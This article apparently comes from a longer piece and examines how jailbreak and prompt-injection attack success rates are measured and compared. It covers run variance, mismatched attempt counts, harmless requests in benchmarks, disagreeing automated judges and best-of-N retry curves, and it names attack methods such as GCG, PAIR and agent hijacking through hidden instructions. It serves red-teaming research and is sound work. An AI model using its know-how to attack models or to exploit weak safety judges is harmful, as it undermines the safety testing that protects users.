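One search per request is still an efficient use of a fixed number of runs when estimating an average over a class of requests. The estimate is less reliable for methods that search once for a single piece of text that works with any request, then attach it to all 50. All 50 outcomes then depend on one run, and if that run was lucky, the overall rate is too high.

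Sending finished attacks to the model again doesn't show how much results vary between searches. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that randomness in some models' answers changes a benchmark's rates by at most 1% to 3%, but a new search could change them by much more. Fixed random seeds make a result easier to repeat but don't show what another seed would have given. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduced 30 attacks, used fixed seeds or deterministic settings wherever it could. Even then, results may not repeat exactly. When Alotaibi and Ahmed re-sent 700 identical prompts to a model that always picks its most probable next word, 6.3% of the answers changed because the software had grouped the prompts differently.

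*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) treats each seed of the search as a separate run and tests the best attack from each run on 60 new items per task. It calculates intervals by resampling both the runs and the items 10,000 times, so the intervals account for random variation between runs as well as the choice of items.

### When two rates are comparable

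Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who calls one attack method better than another is making a claim that goes beyond the answers they collected.
2. The observed rate is therefore an estimate. It estimates the probability that the method succeeds on a request from some population, under certain conditions and by a certain definition of success.
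3. Two estimates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable.
4. Each rate must also measure its quantity validly. The requests must really be harmful, and the judge's verdicts must match the definition of success.
5. Many published comparisons fail at step 3 or step 4.

The example for the third step is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. A significance test wouldn't help either, because it accounts only for chance variation.

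The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is an empirical claim, supported by well-known examples rather than a count of affected papers. The argument also does not apply to some uses of attacks. For example, a tester can prove that a model is able to give a harmful answer by showing one, without measuring a success rate.

The following invented data show how easily step 3 goes wrong. A method has three templates, which are fixed texts into which the tester inserts a request, and tries each template once on four requests:

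| Invented data | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | harmful | harmful | refused | refused |
| Template 2 | harmful | refused | harmful | refused |
| Template 3 | refused | refused | refused | refused |

Four of the 12 attempts succeed, which is 33%. The best single template succeeds on 50% of the requests, and 75% of the requests have at least one template that works. Papers call all three figures attack success rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two well-known papers both use the name "Top-1", one for the best template's rate and the other for the share of requests on which any attempt worked.

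### One answer against the best of 392

Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who attacked a version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, GCG. GCG improved its prompt for 500 steps, and the judge was given one answer to the final prompt. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected eight answers under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge.

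If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent answers will be harmful. The 89% and the 31% therefore estimate different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also get 392 attempts, using prompts it produced during its run.

They then tested whether the model's settings themselves mattered. For two sizes of Llama 2, they took 100 harmful requests and collected 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose clearly as the settings became more random.

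An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that under a cautious setting, 20 of 100 requests always get a harmful answer and the other 80 never do. Under a more random setting, each of the first 20 has an 80% chance of getting a harmful answer, and each of the other 80 has a 5% chance. The average for a single answer is 20% in both cases. With 49 answers per request, the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is still 20% under the cautious setting but about 94% under the random one, because even a 5% chance usually produces a success in 49 attempts.

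An obvious baseline is therefore to send the unchanged request repeatedly. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, but gave the unchanged requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline on Llama 2 7B with 50 answers per request and a very random sampling setting, and the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, and most had stayed below 60%.

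The 83% figure calls for some caution because the judge was not identical to the original one, and very random settings can produce garbled text that a judge scores incorrectly. The result still shows that comparing an attack method with a single unchanged attempt can credit the method with gains that come from repetition. The unchanged request, repeated as many times as the attack is allowed to try, serves as the random baseline.

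### Harmless requests and uneven judges

The requests in that study also illustrate a failure at step 4. Some are harmless, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. We can learn little about safety from a high success rate on such requests, including the 83%, which comes from the same list.

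Judges cause a different problem. Suppose a share *a* of the answers is truly harmful. The judge recognises some of these and wrongly flags some of the others, so

expected rate = *a* × (share of harmful answers flagged) + (1 − *a*) × (share of harmless answers flagged)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. For one model, the judge flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so it is expected to flag 46% of all answers. For the other, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60% overall. The second model looks less safe, although the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

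In practice, judges of whether an attack succeeded can disagree enough to reverse the ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one attack that, judged by a set of fixed rules, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### From 96.0% to 2.7%

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested how much such choices matter within a single study. They ran eight attack methods against three small open models, with the same 50 requests for each, and used three judges to assess the answers. The first looks for typical refusal phrases and counts an answer as harmful if it finds none. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, which follows written criteria and checks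 whether the answer is specific and convincing.

| Attack method, average over three models | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight methods with the first two judges and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that the classifier's scoring program had selected from one model, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The classifier gives DeepInception no successes, so it isn't consistently the most lenient or the strictest judge.

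The low figure for translation is therefore more believable than the high one, but this doesn't show that Qwen3-30B is a reliable judge in general. Nobody had checked its verdicts against human labels in this setting. It also generated the persuasive prompts, and its verdicts then ranked that method first.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of attempts for two methods on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In the first comparison, a method called rewriting had five starting points with up to five rounds of revision from each, while DeepInception had one answer per request. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of the requests and DeepInception on 32%. In the second comparison, rewriting had one starting point with up to five rounds, and DeepInception had five answers per request. Rewriting then succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 percentage points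 to trailing by 50.

The experiment can't show how much of this comes from the number of answers alone. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts, and each starting point leads to different prompts. An equal limit of five answers also doesn't equalise the effort, because rewriting calls the model to revise its prompts and check for refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues report no significance tests and didn't repeat the whole procedure. If we treat the requests as independent, Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the first comparison and less than 0.00001 for the second. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, although the exact size of each gap is uncertain. The absolute rates apply only to these small, mostly old models.

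### More attempts, more false alarms

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times, at an ordinary level of randomness. With a single answer per request, all three judges had found no successes. With 100 answers, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition revealed harmful answers that a single test had missed, but it also gave each judge 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

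A small calculation shows how fast such mistakes add up. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer and that the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently of one another. The tester counts a request as a success if the judge flags at least one answer:

| Answers per request | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests wrongly counted as successes | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 98.1% |

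If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, a method that never succeeds will score 39.5% when it is given 50 answers per request. A method that truly succeeds on 30% of requests with one answer each would score about 31% and rank lower. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers can therefore be far too inaccurate for the best of 50.

The table is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge always misclassifies the same kind of answer, its mistakes will be concentrated on a few requests, and the total will rise more slowly. But running the same judge again won't remove these mistakes, because it will repeat them.

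*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate according to the automated judge, but the lowest after correction for the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. The paper also reports that judges do little better than a coin flip on the output of attacks. This result applies to a difficult sample, because people labelled only answers that one automated judge had already flagged. That excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

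The correction is also rough. It multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are genuine, as if each request had only one flagged answer. If 20% of flagged answers are genuine and a request has ten independent ones, the probability that at least one is genuine is 89%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This doesn't help when the model never fulfils a request, because all the flagged answers are then false, so a person still has to read some of them.

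Another precaution is to judge every apparent success a second time, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did in a study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. If two judges each wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, both flag the same harmless answer only once in 10,000. With fifty attempts per request, false successes then occur on about 0.5% of requests, compared with 39.5% for a single judge. In practice the benefit is smaller, because judges share weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

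Automated judges can also miss successful attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the judge refused to assess 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second judge found 167 of these harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences tested. A human reader who checked 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, judged 494 harmful, while the automated judges flagged 402. Testers can't assume that automated rates are always too high, so they need human labels for each method and model they compare.

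### Best variant, average variant and all variants together

Most attack methods have settings, and papers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The *variant sensitivity measure* shows how far the best setting is from the average one:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

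Variant sensitivity is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. *Union coverage* is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. For the three templates above, the best success rate is 50% and the mean is 33%, so the variant sensitivity is 0.33. The union coverage is 75%.

Maple and colleagues tested nine variants of the method PAIR and 36 of a method called bijection learning, each on 100 requests:

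| Method and model | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Methods can rank differently by average rate than by best rate. A method with a best rate of 80% and a variant sensitivity of 0.8 averages 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2 averages 40%. The second is the safer choice for a tester who doesn't know which settings suit a new model.

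Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which variants the researchers include. The nine PAIR variants combine three templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement, so six of them are shorter searches than the other three. On Mistral-7B, the three variants with three rounds have a mean rate of 59% and a variant sensitivity of 0.14, compared with 0.43 for all nine. For bijection learning on the same model, 30 of the 36 variants have a rate of 28% or less. The other six average 66% and have a variant sensitivity of 0.19, compared with 0.80 for all 36. Variant sensitivity is therefore meaningful only with a list of the variants and a reason for including each one.

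Union coverage has a different weakness, because every additional variant is also an additional attempt. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates succeed on different requests. On Mistral-7B with one round, the three templates succeed on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeds on 48%. If their successes were unrelated, that figure would be 49%. But repeating one template three times would also succeed on new requests, and the study has no such control. Comparing the three templates used once each with the best template used three times would settle the question.

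False alarms could also inflate union coverage. A judge that errs on 1% of answers would wrongly count 30% of requests as successes after 36 attempts. The Llama-3.1-8B results are some evidence against this, because the judge flagged none of the 2,400 answers to 24 of the bijection variants. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate on such answers is probably below about 0.13%. The rate may be higher on answers to the other 12 variants, which the model seems to have understood better.

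### If the attacker can retry

Someone attacking a real system needs only one attempt to work. If many attempts are easy to make, the best of them measures the danger better than a single answer does. The only objection to the 89% for Generation Exploitation is then that GCG wasn't also scored on the best of many attempts. Maple and colleagues add that an attacker can also switch between variants, so even the best variant's rate understates what is possible.

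The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues for counting repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested attacks on *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

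How much retrying helps depends on how much the cases vary in difficulty. If every task had a 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed on all five. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a similar example from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injection attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would have succeeded in 99% of cases, so some cases must be much harder than average.

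*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) provides a formula for this situation. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is then the product of

(β + *i*) / (α + β + *i*) for *i* = 0, 1, …, *N* − 1

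With α = 0.37 and β = 7.5, the formula fits only roughly. It reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures for one and 100 attempts but gives 28% instead of 33.6% for ten. For large *N*, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power of −α. With α = 0.37, halving that share takes about 6.5 times as many attempts, whereas with equal chances each halving would take a fixed number of additional attempts.

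A single best-of-many figure therefore can't replace the curve of success against the number of attempts. Papers that use the best of many should report this curve for every method and for the unchanged request under the same settings. They should also report the resources each attempt uses, including calls to other models, and the judge's false-alarm rate at the largest number of attempts. Regardless of how many attempts each run includes, researchers should repeat the complete search with new random draws because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a hundred answers within one run still count as only one run.

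The right-hand end of the curve is realistic only if the attacker can recognise the successful attempt and the provider allows that many attempts. Recognising success is easy if an agent sends the stolen files, but harder if one correct set of instructions is among 391 wrong ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often led to suspended accounts.

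Developers publish different kinds of results, as VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison of their safety documents on hidden instructions showed. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts in tests of coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test with known attacks. Even Anthropic's figures for one attempt are not comparable with that score, because the companies used different attacks and tasks.
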